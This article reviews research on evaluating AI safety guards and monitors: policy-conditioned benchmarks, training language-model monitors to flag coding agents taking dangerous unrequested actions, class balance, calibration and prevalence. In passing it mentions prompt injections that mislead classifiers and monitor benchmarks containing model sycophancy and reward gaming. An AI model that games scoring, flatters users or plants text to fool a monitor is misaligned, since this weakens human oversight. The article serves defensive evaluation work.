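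That result alone is weak evidence of a defect, because a classifier can solve OmniCompliance from the scenario and loses nothing by ignoring the rule. The researchers therefore built a test in which neither part is enough. Each of its 200 templates combines two rules with two scenarios. In one template, the rule sets balance limits below which a bank may run simplified checks on dormant accounts:

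| | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| Limits: retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each label, so a word-count model scores exactly 0.500. The probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 depending on the underlying model, and Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Those two guards work from fixed categories of harm and never receive the rule, so they could not have done better. Latent Policy Guard receives the rule but scored only 0.535.

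The researchers then gave Latent Policy Guard a list of policies and examined the 182 cases it flagged. When they replaced the violated rule with its permissive counterpart, only 7.1% of the verdicts changed, although the guard cited the right clause more than 90% of the time. On DynaBench, the guard ranked items better with no policy (0.913) than with the correct one (0.681). The researchers' explanation is that the policy text pushed useful parts of the conversation out of the guard's input window.

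Letting a model reason before answering did work. A general Llama model with eight billion parameters scored 0.507 when it had to answer in a single token, and 0.849 when it could reason step by step first. This run covered only 40 of the templates and one prompt, so the figure is rough, but it shows that the task is solvable. It also suggests that an operator who wants to adapt a classifier by rewriting its policy should test a reasoning model, despite the extra time and cost, and check that its verdicts change when the policy does.

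### Policies from eight domains

Most guards come with harm categories that their developers chose. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such guards handle rules from outside sources. The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. With help from GPT-4o, they extracted over 1,000 rules. They then had language models with little or no safety training write texts that break each rule, and used further prompting to produce benign texts on the same topics. The benchmark has more than 100,000 items.

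Kang and colleagues evaluated 19 guards and present none of them as their own system. These are the F1 scores of five guards in five of the domains, with the messaging part standing for social media:

| Guard | Social media | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 0.711 | 0.904 | 0.802 | 0.638 | 0.850 |
| WildGuard | 0.760 | 0.865 | 0.764 | 0.550 | 0.802 |
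| LLM Guard (runs on GPT-4o) | 0.768 | 0.859 | 0.710 | 0.490 | 0.839 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.621 | 0.585 | 0.566 | 0.390 | 0.835 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.612 | 0.496 | 0.442 | 0.138 | 0.816 |

Scores vary a good deal across domains. Llama Guard 3 seems to work reasonably well on cybersecurity but to be nearly useless on code. None of the 19 guards exceeded an F1 of 0.640 on code, which is below the 0.667 that flagging every item in a balanced set would give.

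Kang and colleagues' results support a weaker version of their conclusion that guards specialise by domain. They name LLM Guard as the social-media specialist, yet it leads the next-best guard there by at most 3.2 points and scores higher on finance than on any part of social media. IBM's two Granite Guardian models have the top F1 in seven of the benchmark's twelve columns, including finance, law, education and code. Much of the variation seems to arise because some guards are better overall and some domains are harder for all guards.

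These results also don't show whether a classifier fails because it ranks content poorly or because its threshold is poorly set. Azure Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, has an F1 of zero on finance. It may score fraud no higher than ordinary financial advice, or it may score fraud higher but still below its threshold. Kang and colleagues avoid score-based metrics because several commercial services return no scores, and because nobody has shown that the other guards' probabilities are calibrated. The second reason does not rule out AUROC, which needs no calibration.

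### Training on a neighbouring domain

The guards in *GUARDSET-X* were finished products, but a developer who lacks data from a new domain can also train a classifier on data from a related one. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, by researchers from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tests their own training recipe on Qwen3, a family of openly available models. They fine-tuned each model to answer a classification question with a single token, 1 or 0, and measured the probability it gave to 1.

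The target task was to detect records in which a coding agent did something dangerous that nobody had requested. The records came from four simulated environments, two for training and two for testing. Training only on synthetic chatbot conversations about cyberattacks produced 75% of the improvement that training on agent records did. For example, using invented numbers, if training on agent records raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.90, training on the cyberattack conversations would have raised it to 0.85. Less closely related data, such as conversations about chemical weapons or film reviews, helped less.

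Data from a neighbouring domain also helped when some agent records were available. Performance on the target task was still improving when the mix contained 14 times as many cyberattack conversations as agent records. A model trained to resist prompt injections (text planted to mislead the classifier) in users' messages also became more robust to similar injections in an agent's own messages.

The training recipe had two side effects. In *overflowing*, a model trained with the question "Is this a cyber attack?" also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation. In *sticking*, a model kept answering the question it was trained on after the prompt changed. When asked whether the user was French, it still said yes to cyberattacks, although it would have answered correctly before training.

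Sticking is most likely when the text in the new task looks like the training data, as it would if a hate-speech classifier were moved to crisis detection on the same kind of social-media posts. Training the model afterwards on general instructions largely corrected both problems and reduced accuracy on the original task only slightly. The study covers few tasks and mostly one family of models, so the 75% may not hold for other pairs of domains.

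### The same harm in another format

A classifier can also fail when a familiar kind of harm appears in an unfamiliar format. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by training their own guard model. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one in three formats: a multi-turn conversation, a record of one agent's actions, and a record of several agents working together. They fine-tuned a small version of Qwen3Guard on all the versions, with an objective that makes the model's internal representations of different versions of the same case more similar.

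They tested the result, UniGuard, on three benchmarks whose formats differ from its training data. ATBench contains agent records, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench supply a policy with each item. The scores are F1:

| Guard | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Prompts and answers | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.567 | 0.236 |
| AgentDoG | Agent records | 0.711 | 0.606 | 0.659 | 0.659 |
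| PolicyGuard | Policy violations | 0.071 | 0.876 | 0.720 | 0.555 |
| DynaGuard | User-written policies | 0.605 | 0.593 | 0.755 | 0.651 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | All formats | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.749 | 0.687 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 0.665 | 0.818 | 0.769 | 0.751 |

UniGuard gained 45 points on average over the model it started from, and lost only 0.35 points on ordinary prompts and answers. Without the training objective that pulls versions together, its average score on the new formats was about 20 points lower, so training on more formats doesn't explain the whole gain.

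It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better ranking. A guard can rank items well and still have a very low F1 because it rarely flags anything. For example, a larger Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.908 on OmniCompliance but an F1 of 0.158. DynaBench is also one of the four degenerate benchmarks. About 49% of its items are violations, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.66, which is what AgentDoG scored. Pham and colleagues make no claim about new kinds of harm, and UniGuard's training cases all come from general safety datasets.

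A format problem can sometimes be fixed without training. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tested WildGuard, a general guard from AllenAI, on the TRIDENT finance texts in two formats. WildGuard's AUROC was 0.512 when the texts were presented as user prompts and 0.874 when the same texts were presented as assistant answers. Testing only the first format would have suggested that WildGuard does not work in finance.

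In other cases, the format leaves out the evidence. Hossain and colleagues' plan monitor, NEXUS, combines nine rules with a learned risk score. It reached an F1 of 0.949 on test cases they generated themselves and 0.861 on R-Judge. Within R-Judge, it scored at least 0.89 on finance, programming and web records but only 0.518 on smart-home devices.

NEXUS's F1 dropped to 0.591 on AgentHarm, where paired harmful and benign tasks often share tools. Its precision was 0.508 and its recall 0.705, so it flagged about 124 of the 176 harmful tasks and 120 of the 176 benign ones. It could barely tell them apart without seeing the user's request. Flagging all 352 tasks would have given a higher F1.

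### One general classifier or several specialised ones

The best argument for a general classifier is that specialised ones can fail badly on input they weren't built for. PolicyGuard's F1 fell from 0.876 on its own benchmark to 0.071 on agent records. A general guard also has less need of a router, which can send items to the wrong specialist. General safety training can carry over surprisingly well, too. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, two guards trained for general safety ranked regulatory violations in OmniCompliance better than the probe did without OmniCompliance data. When the cases were presented as answers, WildGuard scored 0.875 and Qwen3Guard 0.908, compared with the probe's 0.783, though on a somewhat different selection of test cases. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.749 in that format. The paper presents the probe as better than deployed guards, but it cites Llama Guard 3's score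 of 0.689 from when the cases were presented as prompts.

Specialised classifiers do better when the operator knows what kind of input to expect. In the UniGuard comparison, using the best specialist for each benchmark would give a mean F1 of 0.781, compared with 0.687 for UniGuard and 0.751 for GPT-5.2. This comparison favours the specialists, since the team that made PolicyGuard also made PolicyGuardBench, the team that made DynaGuard also made DynaBench, and AgentDoG and ATBench share several authors. UniGuard is also much smaller than the specialists.

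The Lexsi Labs probe is a cleaner comparison because only the calibration data changed. On three outside sets of harmful and harmless prompts, a probe built from safety data alone scored 0.767, 0.931 and 0.649. Adding the compliance data lowered these scores to 0.687, 0.855 and 0.624. However, a single direction has little capacity to represent several kinds of harm, and the monitor-training study found that a full language model benefited from training on mixed data. For most operators, a general guard fine-tuned on whatever data they have from their own domain is therefore the sensible starting point. A separate classifier makes sense where the domain's definition of harm conflicts with the general one, or where the decision requires evidence that isn't in the general guard's input.

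An average over domains is a poor basis for choosing a classifier. The probe and the word-count model have the same mean AUROC, but on legal questions the probe scored 0.549 and the word-count model 0.865, while the probe scored far higher on OmniCompliance. An average also gives each dataset equal weight, regardless of the mix of traffic an operator receives. A mental-health service needs to know how a classifier ranks messages from people in distress, which none of these five studies tested.

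## How is a class-balanced benchmark built, and what does it show?

The word "balanced" has two meanings in papers on safety benchmarks. A class-balanced benchmark has about as many harmful items as benign ones. Other benchmarks are balanced across categories of harm, so that fraud gets as many items as self-harm. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which tests whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests, is balanced in this second way. Its 440 instructions, ten on each of 44 topics, are all unsafe, so a chatbot that refused everything or a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

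A benchmark can also have an even split of harmful and benign items but very uneven harm categories. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards on 79,331 items, 54.7% of them unsafe. Only 173 of the 43,393 unsafe items concern suicide or self-harm, so a guard that missed all 173 would lose 0.4 percentage points of recall. EthicalEye, a small classifier for toxic language, ranks eighth on overall recall (60%) even though it catches only 42% of the suicide items and 19% of the violent ones. Giving the eight harm categories equal weight would lower its recall to 54% and put it in tenth place.

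### Why use equal numbers?

On a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, a classifier that flags everything gets half of them wrong. *XSTest* (2023) has a similar mix, but it was designed to catch chatbots that refuse too much. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. A chatbot that answers everything would score perfectly on those, so *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe questions, each made by changing a safe one as little as possible. An invented pair in this style is "How do I shoot a portrait of my neighbour?" and "How do I shoot my neighbour?" A classifier that reacts only to the word "shoot" will get one of the two wrong.

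Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) pair their items more strictly in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. (This Hu did not write Safety-Flag.) The benchmark tests language models that monitor other models for misbehaviour. Each of its 1,505 examples of misbehaviour comes with a benign response to the same task. In the coding tasks, for example, each pair has a secure and an insecure program that do the same job. For sycophancy, they kept a wrong answer only if the same model had answered correctly before they added a misleading hint. A monitor can't do well on these pairs by learning which topics tend to go with misbehaviour.

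Pairing has drawbacks too. For cases where a model games how its work is scored, Yang and colleagues kept only tasks that gave a clear pair, but real cases are often unclear. Some of their question-answering labels are based on which of two replies people preferred, and the other reply wasn't necessarily harmful.

Equal numbers also let researchers estimate both error rates about equally well. If a classifier's true error rate is p, the rate measured on n randomly drawn items has a standard error of

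$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. With 10 false alarms on 100 benign items, the false-positive rate is 10% and the standard error is 3 points, so the interval is about plus or minus 6 points, or 4% to 16%. Now suppose that a researcher who can afford to label 200 items makes 180 of them benign and 20 harmful. The interval around a 10% false-positive rate shrinks to plus or minus 4 points, but the interval around a 10% miss rate grows to plus or minus 13.

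The formula is an approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred items. The paper finds that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test items many times, also perform poorly. For 10 false alarms in 100 items, the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. The choice of interval matters most when a classifier makes no errors. With 0 errors in 100 items, both the formula and the bootstrap give an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval goes up to 3.7%.

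### How Hu built Safety-Flag

Safety-Flag combines seven public benchmarks into one test. Hu took 198 to 200 items from each, about half of them harmful, for a total of roughly 1,400.

| Source | What the model judges | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | A prompt and a chatbot's answer | Any of 14 categories of harm |
| XSTest | A question to a chatbot | The unsafe questions |
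| Ethics | A description of an action | Immoral actions |
| WildGuard | A prompt, sometimes a jailbreak | Harmful prompts |
| Aegis | A prompt or interaction | Anything the source labels unsafe |
| ToxiChat | A dialogue derived from Reddit | Toxic content |
| ToxiGen | A statement about a group of people | A human toxicity rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 |

(ToxiChat is not the same dataset as ToxicChat, the collection of Vicuna prompts.)

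Hu keeps each source's definition of harm and only converts the labels to "flag" or "do not flag". Most conversions are direct. For ToxiGen, ratings of 4 and 5 become "flag", ratings of 1 and 2 become "do not flag", and statements rated 3 are left out. Leaving these out probably makes the ToxiGen part easier than an unfiltered sample.

Every model then classifies the same items. A general-purpose model outputs (A) to flag an item or (B) not to flag it, along with a confidence score from 1 to 10. Hu calculates a second confidence score from the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters. Hu also publishes every verdict and the item identifiers so that other researchers can test new models on the same set.

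To check the labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items, 25 from each source except ToxiGen, without seeing the original labels. Hu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa with the original labels was 0.89 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude, which in a balanced sample of this size means about 8 and 10 disagreements.

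Half of the disagreements were on Aegis. The published kappas imply that GPT-5.5 rejected 4 of the 25 Aegis labels and Claude rejected the same 4 plus one more. These labels may be wrong, or Aegis may follow a different policy from the two models. Twenty-five items are too few to estimate how common the problem is. Since both judges are language models, the check can't show whether people would agree with the labels.

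### Models fail in opposite directions

Hu tested six general-purpose models with openly available weights and added several others for reference, including two from OpenAI. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | Macro-F1 | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.863 | 0.126 |
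| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.824 | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.793 | 0.195 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.733 | 0.197 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.639 | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.443 | 0.368 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (reference) | 9.7% | 19.4% | 0.853 | Not available |
| GPT-4.1-mini (reference) | 5.7% | 24.9% | 0.843 | 0.146 |

Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of the benign items, while OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of the harmful ones. On a test set with only harmful items, Llama would have come second, just behind Gemma.

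Hu summarises the direction of a model's errors by subtracting its miss rate from its false-alarm rate. This gives +0.77 for Llama and −0.44 for OLMo, and neither 95% interval includes zero. The score shows only which error is more common, so a model that got half of each class wrong would score zero, the same as a perfect model.

Hu's further conclusion that models trade one kind of error for the other holds only loosely. Qwen2.5-32B makes fewer errors of both kinds than Mistral-7B, and GPT-5.4-mini makes fewer of both than Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5.4-mini and OLMo flag nearly the same share of benign items, yet OLMo misses almost three times as many harmful ones.

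All six open models are overconfident. Their confidence, calculated from the letter probabilities, averages 94%, while their accuracy averages 74%. Hu shows that one correction factor per model removes most of this gap without changing any verdict. Confidence expressed in words is closer to accuracy, but cruder because it has only ten levels. OLMo has a low calibration error but misses too much harm to be a good moderator. Llama's calibration error is 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on benign ones, because its confidence is very high when it flags an item, whether or not the flag is right.

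Confidence is still useful for deciding what people should review. If reviewers take the half of the items on which a model is least confident, the average error rate on the other half is 15%, compared with 26% on all items. The benefit varies by model. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate drops from 13.6% to 4.4%, but OLMo's drops only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because OLMo makes many of its errors with high confidence.

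### What do the averages hide?

The error rates also differ between sources, as these figures for two of the models show:

| Source | Gemma: benign flagged | Gemma: harmful missed | OLMo: benign flagged | OLMo: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 36% | 13% | 7% | 94% |
| XSTest | 34% | 0% | 9% | 16% |
| Ethics | 25% | 6% | 3% | 79% |
| WildGuard | 25% | 12% | 6% | 31% |
| Aegis | 30% | 6% | 41% | 21% |
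| ToxiChat | 7% | 13% | 2% | 66% |
| ToxiGen | 33% | 2% | 1% | 72% |

OLMo misses an average of 23% of the harmful items in XSTest, WildGuard and Aegis, which consist mostly of requests to a chatbot. It misses 78% on the other four sources. The overall figure of 54% is therefore not the miss rate to expect at a company that screens prompts or at one that screens social-media posts.

OLMo even errs in the other direction on Aegis, where it flags 41% of benign items. Aegis accounts for more than half of OLMo's false alarms, and without it the model's false-positive rate would fall from 10% to about 5%. Some of those benign items may be mislabelled, given the disagreements in the audit, but probably too few to explain the whole difference. Hu found that dropping any one source didn't change how the models ranked by macro-F1 or by error direction. But the models are far apart on these measures,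 so their order can stay the same even if an individual error rate doubles or halves.

Gemma flags 34% of the safe questions in XSTest but only 7% of the benign dialogues in ToxiChat. XSTest's safe questions are designed to provoke false alarms, so an operator whose users rarely ask such questions should expect a lower rate. XSTest also makes miss rates look better. Its unsafe questions are meant to be clearly unsafe, and five of the six open models miss none of them. *XSTest* warns that these questions are not a comprehensive test of safety.

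A benchmark's results also depend on how much weight each source gets. Safety-Flag's sources all have about the same number of items, so a simple average weights them equally. The sources differ greatly in size in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA that includes NVIDIA's own guards. ToxicChat supplies 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts and XSTest only 450, but each gets a third of the weight in the headline F1. If a guard flagged 4% of ToxicChat's roughly 4,700 benign prompts and 30% of XSTest's 250, its average false-positive rate over these two sets would be 17% with equal weights but 5% with all the prompts pooled. Artificial Analysis chose equal weights so that ToxicChat would not dominate, which is reasonable for a general comparison, but neither average predicts the false-positive rate in a particular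 product.

### Comparing models on the same items

Because every model classifies the same items, Safety-Flag can detect smaller differences between models than it could with separate samples. Suppose classifier A flags 10 of 100 benign items and classifier B flags 16. If each had classified its own sample of 100, the 6-point difference would have a 95% interval of about plus or minus 9 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

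But if both classifiers judged the same 100 items, only the items on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose B flagged everything that A flagged, plus six more items. If the two were equally prone to false alarms, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, and all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time (2/64). Using the same items therefore turns an inconclusive result into fairly good evidence that B raises more false alarms on items like these.

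Hu reports that the macro-F1 ranking of five models stays the same when each source is cut to about 100 items. This is limited evidence that the ranking is stable, because the smaller samples come from the same 200 items and the models' scores vary widely, from 0.443 to 0.824. For models with closer scores, such as the two from OpenAI, an operator should look at the items on which they disagree.

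### Do dedicated guards do better?

Hu ran four guard models on the same items, except those from Ethics, because the guards were not built to judge everyday morality. The last row gives the six general-purpose models' average on the remaining sources.

| Guard | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
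| WildGuard (7B) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis (7B) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| General-purpose average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |

All four guards raise fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average, but Llama-3.1-8B pulls that average up a lot. The other five general-purpose models average about 23%. Guards do not always raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, since OLMo, at 11%, raises fewer than either WildGuard or Aegis. WildGuard still combines a fairly low false-alarm rate with few misses.

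ShieldGemma misses half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. It misses most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which has 14 categories. Safety-Flag counts a harmful item outside those four types as a miss even if ShieldGemma correctly applied its own policy. This is the right way to count for an operator who needs all 14 categories, but it makes ShieldGemma look worse than it is for one who needs only the four.

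Training data can distort the comparison in the other direction. The WildGuard and Aegis guards were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names, and the averages in the table seem to include those benchmarks. Both guards may do worse on unfamiliar data. Hu finds that the guards' calibration advantage remains on sources with no documented overlap, where their calibration error averages 0.13.

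### Swapping the answer letters

Hu also tested whether the prompt's wording affects the direction of errors, using all twelve pairings of four models with three sources. Rephrasing the instructions reversed the direction in one pairing. Swapping the letters, so that (A) meant "do not flag" and (B) meant "flag", reversed it in four.

OLMo showed the largest reversal, on Ethics. With the original letters, it missed 80% of the immoral actions and flagged 3% of the acceptable ones. After the swap, it missed 2% and flagged 73%. OLMo seems to favour answer (B) whatever it means, while Gemma, which showed the other two reversals, seems to favour (A).

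Hu attributes this position bias to Gemma and OLMo because only their errors changed direction, but Llama's results also changed considerably. Its false-positive rate on the three sources fell from an average of 88% with the original letters to 37% after the swap. Llama still flagged more benign items than it missed harmful ones, so the direction of its errors stayed the same.

These results give less reason to trust the headline figures of 85% for Llama and 54% for OLMo, because each was measured with a single prompt in which "flag" is always answer (A). Hu uses the same prompt for all the general-purpose models, which makes the comparison consistent but doesn't remove the bias, because some models favour (A) and others (B). Asking each question with the answers in both orders and averaging the results would be a simple improvement. The guards answer in their own formats, so comparing a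 guard with a general-purpose model also partly compares their prompts.

### Is recall the metric that matters?

Harsh and colleagues, by contrast, rank all 14 guards on their nearly balanced benchmark by recall. They argue that recall is the critical metric for safety because missing harmful content poses a greater risk than flagging safe content. Alibaba's Qwen Guard comes first with 84%. Llama Guard 4 (33%) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard (25%) come near the bottom, and the researchers describe such behaviour as dangerously conservative.

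Misses can indeed be far more costly than false alarms, for example when a person is at risk of suicide. But recall alone is a poor way to express this preference, since a classifier that flagged everything would come first. An operator who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm still needs to know both rates. Harsh and colleagues report precision instead of the false-positive rate, but the latter follows from their precision, recall and item counts:

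| Guard | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84% | 46% | 0.69 |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 47% | 7% | 0.70 |
| Nemotron Safety | 77% | 31% | 0.73 |
| Granite Guardian | 69% | 25% | 0.72 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 45% | 12% | 0.67 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 25% | 7% | 0.59 |
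| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

Qwen Guard gets its first place by flagging almost half of the benign items. By balanced accuracy, it comes seventh. (The paper lists these values as "ROC-AUC", but they match balanced accuracy calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, not a measure of how well the guards rank items.)

The first two rows show the same guard with the same outputs. Harsh and colleagues count its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. Counting it as safe would move the guard from first place to tenth. Neither choice is wrong in general. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), who built the FlexBench benchmark for this problem, point out that platforms differ in how strictly they define harm and change their definitions over time. But when a ranking depends this much on how one label is counted, it mostly reflects the guards' operating points, meaning how strictly each one is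 set to flag content.

Some of the criticism of the low-ranked guards is justified. Qwen Guard in its lenient setting and GPT-OSS Safeguard both flag about 7% of benign items, but Qwen Guard catches 47% of the harmful ones and GPT-OSS Safeguard only 25%. A high threshold for flagging therefore doesn't fully explain GPT-OSS Safeguard's low detection rate on this benchmark.

### Where the harmful and benign items come from

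The even split in the 14-guard benchmark hides a very uneven mix of sources:

| Source | Benign items | Harmful items |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0 | 103 |
| StrongREJECT | 0 | 154 |
| BeaverTails | 0 | 11,553 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 35,938 | 31,583 |

Three of the four sources contain only harmful items, so the benchmark can't show whether a guard that catches them would also flag harmless requests on similar topics. Every guard has 100% precision on those three sources because they contain no harmless items to flag by mistake. Harsh and colleagues acknowledge that drawing benign items from only one source may bias the results. They compare that source with the others and describe the rankings as consistent, but EthicalEye ranks third for recall on RealToxicityPrompts and thirteenth on BeaverTails.

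RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the harmful items, so it largely determines overall recall. Llama Guard 4 catches 92% of the harmful items in HarmBench, 93% in StrongREJECT and 63% in BeaverTails, but only 22% in RealToxicityPrompts, which is the main reason its overall recall is just 33%. Many of the RealToxicityPrompts items are profanity or harassment rather than dangerous requests, so the overall figure would mislead an operator who wants to block dangerous requests.

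The benchmark labels RealToxicityPrompts items using Perspective API scores, not human annotation. An item counts as harmful if its toxicity score, averaged over the prompt and its continuation, exceeds 0.5 for any of seven types of toxicity. The guards seem to have received only the prompts, in which case some labels depend on text they were not given. Recall on these items measures agreement with another classifier as much as detection of harm.

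Harsh and colleagues tested other cut-offs and justify 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their results each of the top five guards has a higher F1 at 0.4. F1 is also a bad guide to this choice, because lowering the cut-off labels more items as harmful, which makes any given flag more likely to be correct. At 0.4, 79% of the items are labelled harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.88, higher than any of the 14 guards. At 0.5, its F1 would be 0.71, still higher than eight of them.

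The other cut-offs also help explain Qwen Guard's 46% false-positive rate. Of the 35,938 benign items, 7,479 have a score of 0.3 or lower. The other 79% score between 0.3 and 0.5, so most of the benign class is borderline by Perspective's measure. The published figures imply that Qwen Guard flags about half of these borderline items and about a quarter of the clearly benign ones. Because there are so many items, the sampling error on the 46% is only about half a percentage point, but the rate would be much lower if the benign class contained fewer borderline texts.

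## What do balanced scores become when harm is rare?

A classifier can keep its benchmark error rates on real traffic and still produce mostly false alarms. Error rates often change in real use too, but we assume here that only the share of harmful items changes.

Let π be the prevalence, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate. Correctly flagged harmful items make up a share πT of all traffic, and wrongly flagged benign items make up (1−π)F. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

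$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

Qwen2.5-32B, the open model with the highest macro-F1 on Hu's class-balanced Safety-Flag benchmark, flags 91.3% of harmful items and 18.6% of benign ones. Its precision is 83% when half the items are harmful and 4.7% when 1% are. In 10,000 posts with 100 harmful ones, it would flag 91 of the harmful posts and 1,841 of the 9,900 benign ones, so reviewers would read about 20 benign posts for each harmful one.

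The same relation is easier to reason about as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{T}{F}$$

For Qwen2.5-32B, T/F is 4.9, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 4.9 at any prevalence. That is useful when the odds start at 1 to 1, but at 1% prevalence they start at 1 to 99, and only 4.7% of the model's flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, T/F would have to be 99, which means a false-positive rate of at most 0.9%. Catching every harmful item would raise precision only to 5.2%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 9.0%.

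### Which metrics move with prevalence?

F1 also depends on prevalence. It equals twice the correct flags, divided by twice the correct flags plus the false alarms and the misses. As shares of all traffic, the false alarms are (1−π)F and the misses are π(1−T), which gives

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi T}{2\pi T+(1-\pi)F+\pi(1-T)}=\frac{2\pi T}{\pi(1+T)+(1-\pi)F}$$

Here are the results for Qwen2.5-32B and for GPT-4.1-mini, which misses more harm (T = 0.751) but raises fewer false alarms (F = 0.057):

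| Prevalence | Qwen2.5-32B: precision | Qwen2.5-32B: F1 | GPT-4.1-mini: precision | GPT-4.1-mini: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.047 | 0.090 | 0.117 | 0.203 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

Qwen2.5-32B has the higher F1 at 50% prevalence, but GPT-4.1-mini has the higher F1 at 10% and below. A ranking by F1 on a balanced benchmark can therefore be wrong for traffic in which harm is rare, even if every error rate stays the same. A ranking by precision doesn't have this problem, because the classifier with the higher T/F has the higher precision at every prevalence.

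*Average precision*, which estimates the area under the precision-recall curve, also falls as harm becomes rarer, because its chance level is about equal to the prevalence, π. A value of 0.30 is below chance on a balanced benchmark but 30 times the chance level when 1% of items are harmful.

Plain accuracy also changes with the proportion of harmful items, and when harm is rare, a classifier can score well by flagging nothing. At 1% prevalence, such a classifier is right on 99% of items, while Qwen2.5-32B is right on 81%. Calibration error changes too. Llama-3.1-8B's error is 0.368 on the balanced items, but would approach the 0.730 it has on benign ones.

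The true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and balanced accuracy stay the same when harm is rare. So does AUROC, because it always compares one item from each class. Qwen2.5-32B's balanced accuracy is 0.86 at any prevalence. These metrics are useful for comparing results from test sets with different mixes, but an operator can't tell from them how many flags will be correct.

### How rare is harm in real traffic?

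The best-known figures for the clinical domain come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of users is three times the share of messages, even though the definition for users is narrower. An operator therefore needs the prevalence for the unit its classifier judges, such as messages or users.

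OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably. If a company estimated the share of suicidal messages by counting a detector's flags, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would roughly double the estimate.

Harmful requests to chatbots are more common. Lin and colleagues found that 7.1% of prompts to the Vicuna demo were toxic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives shares by type of harm from WildChat, a collection of about a million real interactions with ChatGPT: 5.93% for sexual content, 0.79% for violence and extremism, 0.14% for hate and toxicity, and 0.05% for self-harm.

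Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Adult nudity and sexual activity was at 0.07% to 0.08%, down from 0.10% to 0.11% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes that drop to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, so the figures seem to describe what remains after moderation. Harmful posts probably make up a larger share of what the classifiers screen.

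Labelling also affects these figures. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how the company trains reviewers and organises their work.

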